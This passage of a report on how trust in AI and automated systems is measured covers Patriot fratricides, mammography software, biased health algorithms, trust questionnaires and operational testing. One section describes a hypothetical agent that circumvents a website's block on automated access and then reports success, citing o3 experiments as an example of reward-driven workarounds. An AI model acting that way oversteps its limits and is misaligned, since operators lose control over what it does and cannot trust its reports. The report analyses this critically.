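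Benk and Sokol also describe following an AI's advice as only one way to deal with uncertainty. People can also follow a routine, or take a small step and see what happens. A doctor unsure about the frail patient might move her to a bed with closer monitoring for six hours before deciding anything else. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" leaves out this choice. Benk and Sokol want AI to help at three levels: making the choice, picking a strategy for making it, and working out which goals and options matter. In their view, research on trust concentrates on whether to delegate the choice and neglects other ways people and AI could come to agree on what they are doing.

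One reply is that researchers should define the problem more precisely instead of giving up on right answers. Benk and Sokol discuss two papers that take this approach. Guo and colleagues measure reliance against an ideal decision-maker with known goals. Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment cannot show rigorously that people decided badly without a well-defined decision problem. Benk and Sokol answer that requiring a well-defined problem excludes the situations of most interest.

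Without a right answer, $r$ and $w$ have no values, so nobody can say how often the AI led people astray. But Benk and Sokol's proposal has the same problem, because someone would still have to judge whether discussing goals with an AI leads to better decisions. Their paper contains no experiment and doesn't show that people with well-calibrated trust end up less aligned with their AI than others. The claim that trust gets in the way is mainly about what researchers and designers neglect when they focus on trust.

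A hospital could test part of the argument by giving some doctors a risk score for each frail patient, and giving others the same score from software that first asks what the patient wants and which options are open. Senior clinicians and patients' families could then judge the resulting plans without knowing which software a doctor had used. They would sometimes disagree about what makes a good plan, and the hospital could learn from those disagreements too.

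## Deployed systems: field studies and incident reports

A player who trusted Marvin too much lost 16 cents. When people misjudge a system in real use, someone can die, lose medical care or be falsely accused of fraud. Records of such cases show the gaps between behaviour, measurement, belief and need when the stakes are real. But nobody can rerun an accident with one thing changed, so it is often hard to say which of several causes mattered most.

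### Patriot missile defence in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting, and Patriot engaged all nine. The Board judged eight of the intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles did any damage.

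Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, points out that these were two of only 11 engagements by American units, or 18 percent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and if every sortie and every missile counts as one case for Patriot to classify, it made 2 errors in 41,009 cases, an accuracy of 99.995 percent. The calculation is crude, because many of those aircraft never came near a battery, but it shows how little a pilot could have learned about the danger from an accuracy figure.

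The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft's transponder should have identified it as friendly by answering Patriot's encrypted query, but it had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. Patriot could also have sent a simpler, unencrypted query, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no access to the wider picture of the airspace.

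The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. It listed eight contributory factors, including the crew's training and the rules for firing. US Central Command's investigation, as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who knew only the American one might fix the transponders and leave the criteria and the training as they were.

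Accounts of the F/A-18's loss differ more. In 2007, Hawley wrote that the software had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) instead describes radar interference that produced the track of a missile that did not exist. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

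If the later account is right, better classification of aircraft might not have saved the F/A-18. The new precaution also depended on an officer remembering which mode the batteries were in. He either did not know or forgot, so he misunderstood what his order would do.

Patriot's reputation came partly from the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army credited it with great success against Iraqi Scud missiles. Scientists outside the Army dispute how many it hit. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown only that Patriot fires at missiles when it should, not whether it avoids firing at aircraft. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but according to Hawley, users kept believing the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

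Patriot's testing against aircraft was narrow. Razin and Alexander describe a few test intercepts, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. If Patriot had a 2 in 41,000 chance per flight of wrongly firing at a friendly aircraft, a test with 500 flights would have had only about a 2 percent chance of producing at least one such mistake. Testers would have needed about 61,000 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Many wartime flights also had features missing from the tests, so even a much larger test of the same kind might not have been enough.

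Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had nevertheless revealed part of the problem, errors in how Patriot classified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct these errors, and the crews' training did not cover them. Instead, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. It had also cut their training after 1991 and put less experienced people at the controls.

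The gap between what Patriot did and what its crews believed it did therefore best explains the losses. A crew that knew about the classification errors would have had a reason to use its minute to question the track. Patriot's design also fitted the job poorly. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles. If missing one missile could destroy a city, firing makes sense even when the target is probably something else. Over Kuwait and Iraq in 2003, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so firing wrongly was a much more serious concern.

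It is less clear how much the crews were to blame. Razin and Alexander write that in both cases the operators had the time and ability to examine the track and stop the engagement. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He isn't neutral, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, but the British inquiry also counted training among the causes. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the difficulty of staying vigilant as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Tate's condition that the intended people will dependably use a system correctly is hard to meet in a job like that.

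After the second loss, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistake less likely, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence. The Army later taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

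### Computer help with mammograms

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to look at again. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without it. Thirty-one cases were earlier mammograms, originally read as negative, from women who later turned out to have cancer. The software raised the share of these cancers that the radiologists identified from 32 to 42 percent, and the share of women without cancer whom they recalled for further tests from 17 to 24 percent.

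The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first software to help radiologists read mammograms in 1998, and the public insurance programme Medicare increased its payments for using it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used such software for 74 percent of Medicare's screening mammograms. Clinics earned more when they used it, so this reliance did not necessarily reflect trust.

Radiologists needed the detection software to help them find more cancers in ordinary screening, but it did not. In records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of American mammography registries, 271 radiologists read 625,625 digital screening mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without the software. With it, they found slightly more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, but no more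 invasive cancers. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result, so inexperience does not explain it.

These women were not randomly assigned to screening with or without the software, and the analysis could only partly adjust for differences between the two groups. The lack of benefit is more certain than any harm. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it. But half of these radiologists used it for at least 93 percent of their mammograms, and the few they read without it may have been unusual.

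One explanation Tate cites for the difference between experiments and practice is the laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A radiologist might examine every mark carefully for an afternoon but not for a year.

The mix of cases could also explain it. About a quarter of the cases in the reading experiment had cancer, compared with about 5 per 1,000 mammograms in the American records. The software marked an average of 2.8 spots per case, so a radiologist who screens 1,000 women would see 2,800 marks, and only about five of the women would have cancer. She would have good reason to dismiss almost every mark, and might dismiss a real cancer too. Consistent with this, radiologists in the American records recalled no more women with the software than without it. But in records from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from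 90.2 to 87.2 percent after clinics introduced the software. Perhaps radiologists followed the marks at first and later learned to ignore them, but the two sets of records differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Newer AI has done better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

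| Setting | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software | Specificity without software | Specificity with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading experiment, older software | 32% | 42% | 83% | 76% |
| American practice, 2003–2009, older software | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| MASAI trial, newer AI | 73.8% | 80.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because they involve different women and different ways of counting missed cancers. Within MASAI, the gain in sensitivity hardly changes accuracy, which is about 98 percent in both groups because so few women have cancer.

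MASAI mainly measured how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, after a mammogram had found nothing. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20 percent worse, and it succeeded because the confidence interval extends only to 18 percent worse. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI and 29 percent more cancers were detected.

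When those results came out, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported any results. The trial is strong evidence for one way of using AI in one country, but it does not show that the older software worked. That software failed mainly because the conditions in which it was tested differed from those in which it was used. Researchers had measured how it affected radiologists reading a set of cases full of missed cancers, but clinics used it where cancer was rare. MASAI measured something much closer to what women need, although finding a cancer earlier is still only a proxy for saving a life.

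### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

American hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The algorithm scored patients by the likely cost of their care. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, explains in *Turning Lemons into Reflux* that the algorithm offered more care to white patients than to equally sick Black patients, because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same need.

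*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health at a large academic hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be enrolled, the Black share of those enrolled would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

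The algorithm predicted cost well. Patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race, so comparing predicted with actual spending would not have revealed a problem. But its operators needed something other than a cost prediction. Some of them probably also misunderstood what the score predicted, as a hospital would if it read a high score as "very sick".

Cost was an understandable choice of target, since these programmes are partly meant to save money, sick people tend to cost more, and billing records are easy to obtain. But spending also depends on whether a person can get to a doctor and what happens when they arrive. The researchers worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. Few failures have such clear evidence about their cause, because here the researchers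 could change the target and measure the effect.

### A documented 93 percent

MITRE describes a well-known case in which a computer system run by the state of Michigan wrongly accused 40,000 residents of fraud, with an error rate as high as 93 percent. The system could not convert some of the data from older systems, and other records were missing, so it often flagged people for fraud without all the information it needed. Hardly anyone was supervising it, and the problem went on for more than a year.

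If the 93 percent is the share of accusations that were false, the system's accuracy could still have been high. Suppose it checked a million claims and accused 43,000 people of fraud, 40,000 of them wrongly. If it missed no real fraud, it would have been right about 960,000 claims, or 96 percent. An official who knew only the accuracy could have thought the system was working well, even though about 93 percent of the people it accused were innocent.

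All three gaps may have contributed. A test on complete records would not have measured how the system behaved when records were missing. The state treated the system's accusations as findings, when at best they were reasons to look at a file. The state also needed to find fraud without punishing innocent people, which required someone to check the accusations. MITRE's account is brief and second-hand, so it supports this explanation better than any exact division of the blame.

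### The Air Force's target recogniser

In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described an experimental target-recognition program. The program had done well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. With data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official. Its confidence was still 90 percent, and Simpson blamed the training data for the errors.

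Simpson's remarks are the only source for this story. Defense One does not give the number of images or explain what counted as a right answer. The 90 percent could be the program's average confidence or something looser. The general pattern is believable, since many image classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but the two percentages are too vague to use in a calculation.

They also come from a test, and no crew was relying on the program in combat. The program had performed well earlier but did worse under new conditions, and the test exposed this in time. If the program had gone into service, its users could have believed it was more accurate than it was. Suppose analysts had planned to check only the detections that the program scored below 80 percent confidence. If its scores were usually around 90 percent, they would have checked very few, and most of its errors would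 have got through.

More varied data might have helped, but the Air Force can't easily collect it. A self-driving car company can photograph pedestrians from every angle, whereas pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images made from real ones.

The story has also changed in the retelling. Military Times, in an article about drones, wrote that the program had been about 25 percent accurate "in real conditions", but the original report describes a change of sensor in a test. Someone who read only the later version could easily conclude that the Air Force had used the program in the field.

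### Agents that work around restrictions

An autonomous AI agent can fail its operator even when it completes the task. In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to collect records from a public website, but the site blocks automated access to them. The agent gets around the block, collects the records and reports that it has finished.

A test that checks only whether an agent finished its task gives the same score to an agent that stayed within its limits and one that got around them. The operator needed the agent to finish the task within those limits or, failing that, to stop and say that it could not continue. A human employee who finds a door locked usually understands that the employer does not want them to climb in through the window, even if nobody has said so. The main gap in this case is therefore between the agent's behaviour and the operator's need, and it concerns the part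 of the operator's intent that is hardest to write down.

The company could also wrongly assume that the agent will stop when a website blocks it. If the company then looks only at the finished records, it may not learn what the agent did until the website's owner complains.

A model may work around a restriction because it has learned that finishing the task earns reward, as in the experiments with o3, or because it has mistaken the restriction for a technical fault. Its behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right. The remedies differ, since a clearer error message would help only if the model had made a mistake.

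A developer that reported such incidents in its own models would be a good source for what the models did, because it would have the records. It would be a weaker source for how much harm they did, because it would have a reason to play that down. The incidents alone also wouldn't give a failure rate. Ten workarounds would be alarming in 100 attempts to use a restricted website, but much less so in a million.

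### Which cases become known

Investigators study accidents and scandals but rarely look at systems that work. Suppose 1,000 hospitals install an alarm and it fails badly in 50 of them. If half of the failures but only 1 in 100 of the successes are published, readers will see 25 failures and nine or ten successes. Failures will make up more than 70 percent of the published cases, although the alarm failed in only 5 percent of the hospitals.

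Incident reports can also undercount failures, because some are much harder to notice than a lost aircraft. A patient who was never offered extra help has no way of knowing that an algorithm ranked someone healthier above them, and it took researchers with access to both scores and medical records to find the pattern. The public may learn only part of what happened in a military failure. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot, for example, is classified. The number of known incidents could therefore overstate or understate how often systems fail.

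A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Tornado's loss showed that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, whatever its crews believed, but one loss is not enough to predict how often this would happen in the next war, with different aircraft, crews and software.

### Hurricane forecasts

An imperfect system can still suit its job. In June 2025, the US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind on AI forecasts of tropical storms. DeepMind's model has predicted storm paths well but still makes errors, and human forecasters issue the official forecast.

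It suits this purpose for several reasons. A forecast is usually measured by the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions, which is close to what forecasters need to know. Forecasters also find out within days how good each forecast was, so they have many chances to learn when the model is reliable. Radiologists may wait a year or more to learn that they missed a cancer, and Patriot crews could spend an entire career without seeing a false track.

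Forecasters also issue new forecasts every few hours as a storm approaches, so they often have time to correct a poor five-day forecast before anyone has to evacuate. The model does not set off sirens by itself. If it puts a storm in an unlikely place, a forecaster can compare its forecast with those of other models and wait for the next run.

Human checking does not necessarily make the forecast more accurate, though. If the model predicted paths better than the official forecasts did over a season, the forecasters would have done better on average by copying it.

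Even that result would not make the forecasters unnecessary. An average over one season includes few storms of a kind new to the model, and preventing one disastrous error may justify many small losses of accuracy. But the result could also mean that forecasters give the model too little weight. To find out, the Center could look at the storms on which its forecasters departed furthest from the model and count how often they were right. Neither that count nor the distance between a storm's predicted and actual paths would measure how well forecasters decide which stretches of coast to warn and how to describe the danger.

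## Questionnaires and interviews: what operators say about trust

After an accident, investigators have to work out what the operators believed about the system. Testers can ask operators beforehand, usually with a questionnaire. The US Department of Defense has a reason to ask, because its 2022 strategy for responsible AI makes the trust of service members one of its tenets (Mezzacappa, 2025). *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires.

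### What a score can answer

A single-factor questionnaire measures trust as one quantity, using statements that are different wordings of the same question. The average answer indicates whether a person trusts the system. A multi-factor questionnaire scores parts of trust separately, so it can also indicate why people trust the system and in which respects. A single score is enough for a hospital that only wants to know which of two alarms its nurses trust more. If the nurses distrust both, the hospital needs the separate scores to find out why.

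Razin and Alexander group the parts of trust under capability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence means that the system supports the particular goal a person has handed over to it, so it is the part closest to goal alignment. A nurse who learned that the alarm's makers had built it to forecast demand for beds might still rate its capability highly, but she would have reason to rate its benevolence lower.

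More than 60 questionnaires measure trust in automated systems. Short ones suit repeated use during a task, while long ones yield more information but tire people, who then answer carelessly. People can report only what they are aware of, so Razin and Alexander recommend combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour and bodily response.

### Understanding and performance

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that also published Tate's paper. Wojton, Porter and colleagues introduced it in 2020. People rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7, shortened here:

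| Understanding | Performance |
|---|---|
| I know what the system should do | It helps me reach my goals |
| I know its limitations | It performs consistently |
| I know its capabilities | It performs as it should |
| I know how it carries out tasks | I am comfortable relying on its information |
| | It rarely surprises me |

Wojton and colleagues found that answers from samples of military-affiliated people and civilians did fall into these two groups, and that both scores predicted answers to questionnaires on related subjects.

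Suppose two nurses have similar overall averages, 4.2 and 3.8, but view the alarm very differently. The first gives every performance statement a 6 and every understanding statement a 2. She likes the alarm but knows she can't predict it, so training might help. The second gives 2 for performance and 6 for understanding. She may have seen that the alarm doesn't do what she needs, in which case training would waste her time.

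The nurses who think a silent alarm means the patient is safe would score high on both halves of TOAST. It measures how well people think they understand a system, and these nurses would sincerely agree that they know its limitations. An interviewer who knows the right answer could catch the mistake by asking what the alarm will do if nobody has charted anything since midnight.

Averaging can also hide a low rating on the statement about goals. The alarm that sounds ten minutes before a collapse, for example, is too late to help. A nurse might give it 1 for helping her reach her goals, 4 for being comfortable to rely on, and 7 for each of the other three performance statements, because its timing never varies. Its performance score would be 5.2 out of 7. A tester interested in goal alignment should therefore read the answer about goals separately.

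### How well the common scales hold up

Jian, Bisantz and Drury created the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. It has 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five distrust. They regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot treated 50 as larger than 5,000. A model with a single trust factor fitted the answers poorly, scoring 0.887 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Treating trust and distrust as separate factors raised the score to 0.952. A second index, on which lower is better, improved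 from 0.157 to 0.103 but still missed the usual target of 0.06.

The difference matters for people with mixed feelings. A nurse who answers 6 to every statement, whether it expresses trust or distrust, gets a combined score of 4.3. A nurse who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout gets 4.0. The hospital would have trouble telling them apart by these scores, though the first nurse may have found that the alarm works in some places and fails in others.

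However, distrust may not be a separate attitude. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, found the same two groups of answers but warns that the negative wording of the distrust statements could have produced them. Its four studies, with 270, 270, 182 and 180 people, used written descriptions of imaginary AI systems. Trust scores were much higher when the description presented the system as competent or fair. The researchers also cut the questionnaire from 12 statements to three, about confidence, reliability and trust, which worked about as well. The short version is practical to use repeatedly during a shift, but none of its statements concerns the user's goals or understanding.

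Treating any particular score as a pass mark is risky. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the 12-statement questionnaire skews answers upwards, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. Comparing two alarms on the same form is safer, as long as the bias is about the same for both. Comparing scores from different studies is harder. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications, researchers change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow. Few then check whether the new version still works.

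### Stated trust and actual reliance

In the first two CSIRO studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70 percent of the variation in how willing people said they were to use a system. But people who say they trust an imaginary assistant will probably also say they would follow its advice, so behaviour is a harder test. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on trust in automation and found that the average correlation between people's trust and how much they depended on a system was "quite low".

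*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) checked TOAST against real choices. Its 294 online participants sorted pictures of full cartridges and empty casings, and could leave the sorting to software called Helper. Helper was right 90 percent of the time for half of the participants and 60 percent for the rest. In the last part, participants decided whether to use Helper for four pictures at a time, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each error. The correlation between final TOAST scores and the measure of reliance was −0.03. With that many participants, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.1.

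This result is less damning than it looks, because reliance was measured as the slope of a line showing how a person's choices changed as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero, so the result doesn't show whether people with higher scores used Helper more. Sorting by hand was also easy, and participants chose it more than half the time at every penalty level. A participant could trust Helper to be right 90 percent of the time and still sensibly sort by hand.

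The understanding scores are more informative. People who worked with the 60 percent version of Helper rated their understanding of it lower afterward than before they had used it, though they presumably knew more about it by then. The first score reflected an expectation, and the drop may mean that they had discovered how little they knew.

Trust and reliance can diverge even if everyone acts on their trust. Suppose people rely on a system more the further its accuracy, as they judge it, exceeds their own. Call the two judgments $p$ and $h$. If they vary independently across people, with standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_h$, then

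$$\operatorname{corr}(p,\;p-h)=\frac{\sigma_p}{\sqrt{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_h^2}}.$$

People who use the same system see similar performance, so they may largely agree about $p$ while differing widely in self-confidence. If $\sigma_h$ is three times $\sigma_p$, the correlation is only 0.32. Orders, boredom and workload would lower it further. Trust can therefore strongly affect each person even when the correlation is weak, but a weak correlation makes a questionnaire a poor way to predict which nurses will answer the alarm.

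### Agreement with an AI in medical triage

Military researchers have also asked whether people trust an AI more when it decides as they would. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study presented at I/ITSEC, an American conference on military training and simulation. The study is part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on decisions such as battlefield triage, where experts disagree and there may be no right answer. An AI can't be scored as 93 percent accurate on such decisions because there is no agreed set of correct answers, so matching the judgment of a trusted medic may be the best standard available.

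The 263 participants were civilians with no medical training, 218 of them from Reddit. They chose which casualty to treat in several written scenarios, then saw what an imaginary AI had chosen in similar ones. For example, if a participant had picked a child whose quality of life would improve, the matching scenario included a different child with a different injury. Smith and colleagues counted the AI as aligned if it made the same choice, and participants rated the AI on a five-point scale.

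Alignment multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. If 40 percent of people would otherwise have agreed that the AI was trustworthy, that would raise the share to about 55 percent. The correlations were small, 0.15 among the Reddit participants and 0.22 among the others. Some of the statements were about whether the AI's approach matched the participant's own, so the trust score partly measured agreement.

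The effect of explanations is uncertain. Smith and colleagues write that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, but the estimated benefit in their data was larger when people disagreed. Compared with having an explanation available behind a button, having none made the odds of a higher rating 36 percent lower among people who disagreed with the AI and about 10 percent lower among those who agreed. Neither the effect nor the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

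DARPA's programme is about willingness to delegate, which this study did not report, and no participant had to let the AI choose a patient. People who make the same choice may also have different priorities. For example, one person may treat a child because she is young and another because she is nearest. An untrained person with poor judgment would presumably like an AI with the same poor judgment. A stronger study would ask experienced medics to hand over real decisions in an exercise, and have other medics assess what happened to the patients.

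### After a bad start

In one naval trial, service members received a poorly tested AI prototype. They distrusted it immediately and used it little, and they still distrusted it after two more weeks of use and several software patches.

Razin and Alexander offer some reasons why this might happen. Many people expect machines to be nearly perfect and are slow to forgive errors, and a failure in one function can lower trust in unrelated ones. They also cite research in which users did not form trust if performance was below a threshold of 70 to 85 percent, depending on the task. The alarm that is right for 93 percent of patients overall but for 69 percent in one unit could easily fail to gain the trust of the nurses who work there.

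Two weeks is not very long, though, and the patches may have left real faults in place. The trial also had no group that started with the patched version. Comparing such a group's use of the system with that of the original crews would have shown whether the original crews were holding a grudge or judging the patched version fairly.

Early trust can be just as hard to undo. Razin and Alexander describe simulated emergencies in which people followed robots they had already seen make dangerous mistakes. Operators can also reject a system even if they have had no bad experience with it. In the early 2010s, many submariners ignored a new display in their combat system. One anecdotal explanation is that their instructors, retired chiefs, had managed without such a tool and thought junior sailors could too.

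### Whose trust should decide

Plummer (2025), a former Army officer who now works in AI policy, argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that operators' trust should be the decisive standard for military AI. He thinks that if engineers define trustworthiness, they will favour secure systems that prove brittle, and that lawyers will favour systems that make it easy to assign blame. Operators know about heat, lost signals and exhaustion, and they are the ones who die if the system fails. He cites radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He wants Congress to require an assessment of operator trust before any AI system enters production.

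The case for asking operators about trust is strongest where they can choose whether to use a system. According to MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023), people will work around or refuse an AI tool they distrust, however well it performs. A system can't protect anyone if its crew switches it off, and a test that never involved crews could easily miss that risk.

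Tate accepts that such a system is useless, but he separates operators' trust from the confidence that authorities need before they permit its use, which must be based on evidence about the system. His example is the Boeing 737 Max's return to service, when American Airlines publicised that the captain's wife was on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers, but regulators learned nothing about the aircraft from it. Patriot crews also trusted their system in 2003, but their trust did not make its classifications more accurate.

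Operators are also unlikely to see rare failures. If a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, a crew that has used it 200 times has an 82 percent chance of never having seen such a failure. Most crews would truthfully report no dangerous failures, so testers need to pool the records of many crews.

The two positions overlap in practice. Plummer's proposed measures of trust include whether a system works with poor communications, reduces mental load and fails gracefully, all of which testers can check without asking anyone how they feel. He would also weigh the operators' assessment against other criteria, such as cybersecurity. Tate considers a system trustworthy only if the intended people use it correctly.

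They would still disagree about a system that operators love but that tests badly. Tate has the better argument here, because enthusiasm doesn't prevent failures. When operators reject a system that tests well, Plummer is right that ordering them to use it may achieve little. If they reject it because of a fault that the tests missed, the developers should fix the fault, but if the reason is an instructor's opinion, the Navy might do better to retrain the instructor.

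To help decide between Plummer's view and Tate's, the Pentagon could record both test results and operators' ratings when it fields each system, then see which better predicts failures over the next few years. Plummer's case would be much stronger if the ratings predicted better, particularly for failures that the tests had missed, while Tate's would be much stronger if trusted systems failed as often as distrusted ones.

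### Plans that nobody can check in advance

Both positions assume that a system's output is right or wrong and that someone can eventually find out which. Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that this assumption fails when AI drafts plans or predicts what an enemy intends. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. This is close to Benk and Sokol's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. A plan's outcome may not show whether the plan was sound, because the best available plan can fail and one that rested on a coincidence in the data can succeed.

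For such outputs, Pfaff would ask whether the staff and their software together fit the situation, rather than whether the model is reliable. He divides fit into representation, inference and adaptation. The staff would check whether the system presents what matters clearly and without demanding too much effort, whether it produces plausible explanations that suit the context, and whether feedback updates both the staff's and the software's picture of the enemy. They would repeat the check with each round of decisions, because a system may stop fitting within a week. He adds that reliable software can make matters worse, because people stop watching it and lose the skills they would need to take over.

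The argument is persuasive about single plans but goes too far when applied to forecasts. Nobody can check a hurricane forecast in advance either, but forecasters use the record of past forecasts to judge how far to rely on the next one. An army could likewise check whether its software's probabilities for enemy moves are calibrated. Pfaff could reply that an enemy, unlike a storm, may read the forecast and change course, and that an army fights too few similar battles to build up a useful record.

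Ratings of fit also share a problem with questionnaires about trust. Someone has to judge whether an explanation is plausible, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. A staff that likes its software may rate the fit highly for the same reasons it would rate its trust highly. Exercises against a live opponent would be a fairer test. The Army could give some staffs the planning tool with the best accuracy record and others the one with the best ratings for fit, change the situation halfway through, and see which staffs notice first and whose revised plans work. Pfaff's commentary includes no such data.

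## Operational testing: how fitness for a task is established

Military testers call a trial operational when typical users do their own job with a system in conditions like those they will face. An exercise in which army staffs use a planning tool against a live opponent would qualify. Developmental testing usually comes earlier and checks whether the system meets its specification, the written account of what the developer agreed to build. The hospital ran a developmental test when it compared its alarm with stored records. The software reached 93 percent, but because no nurse took part, the test could not show what nurses would do when the alarm sounded or stayed quiet.

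Evaluators use an operational test to judge a system's effectiveness and suitability. Effectiveness is how well typical users accomplish their mission with the system. Suitability is how well they can keep it in service, which depends on factors such as reliability, maintenance, training and staffing. An alarm that helped nurses catch many more deteriorating patients could be effective but unsuitable if the ward needed an extra nurse on every shift to keep the charts current. An alarm that never breaks down and takes five minutes to learn is suitable, but it is ineffective if it sounds too late to help.

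A system can also fail its specification and still do its job. If the contract requires a new score within one second and the software takes five, it fails the requirement, but no nurse would notice the delay. Developmental tests are still worth doing first, because they are cheaper and make causes easier to find. When a nurse misses a patient in an operational test, the cause could be the software, the display, her training or the number of patients she had. Running the same chart through the software again at least shows whether the score was wrong.

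### Level on a benchmark, apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests language models on work its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models that Epoch tested in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent when graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two models have nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task.

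Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so whether the work was good enough depended on whom they were replacing. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company that let a model grade the work could have got a much more favourable result.

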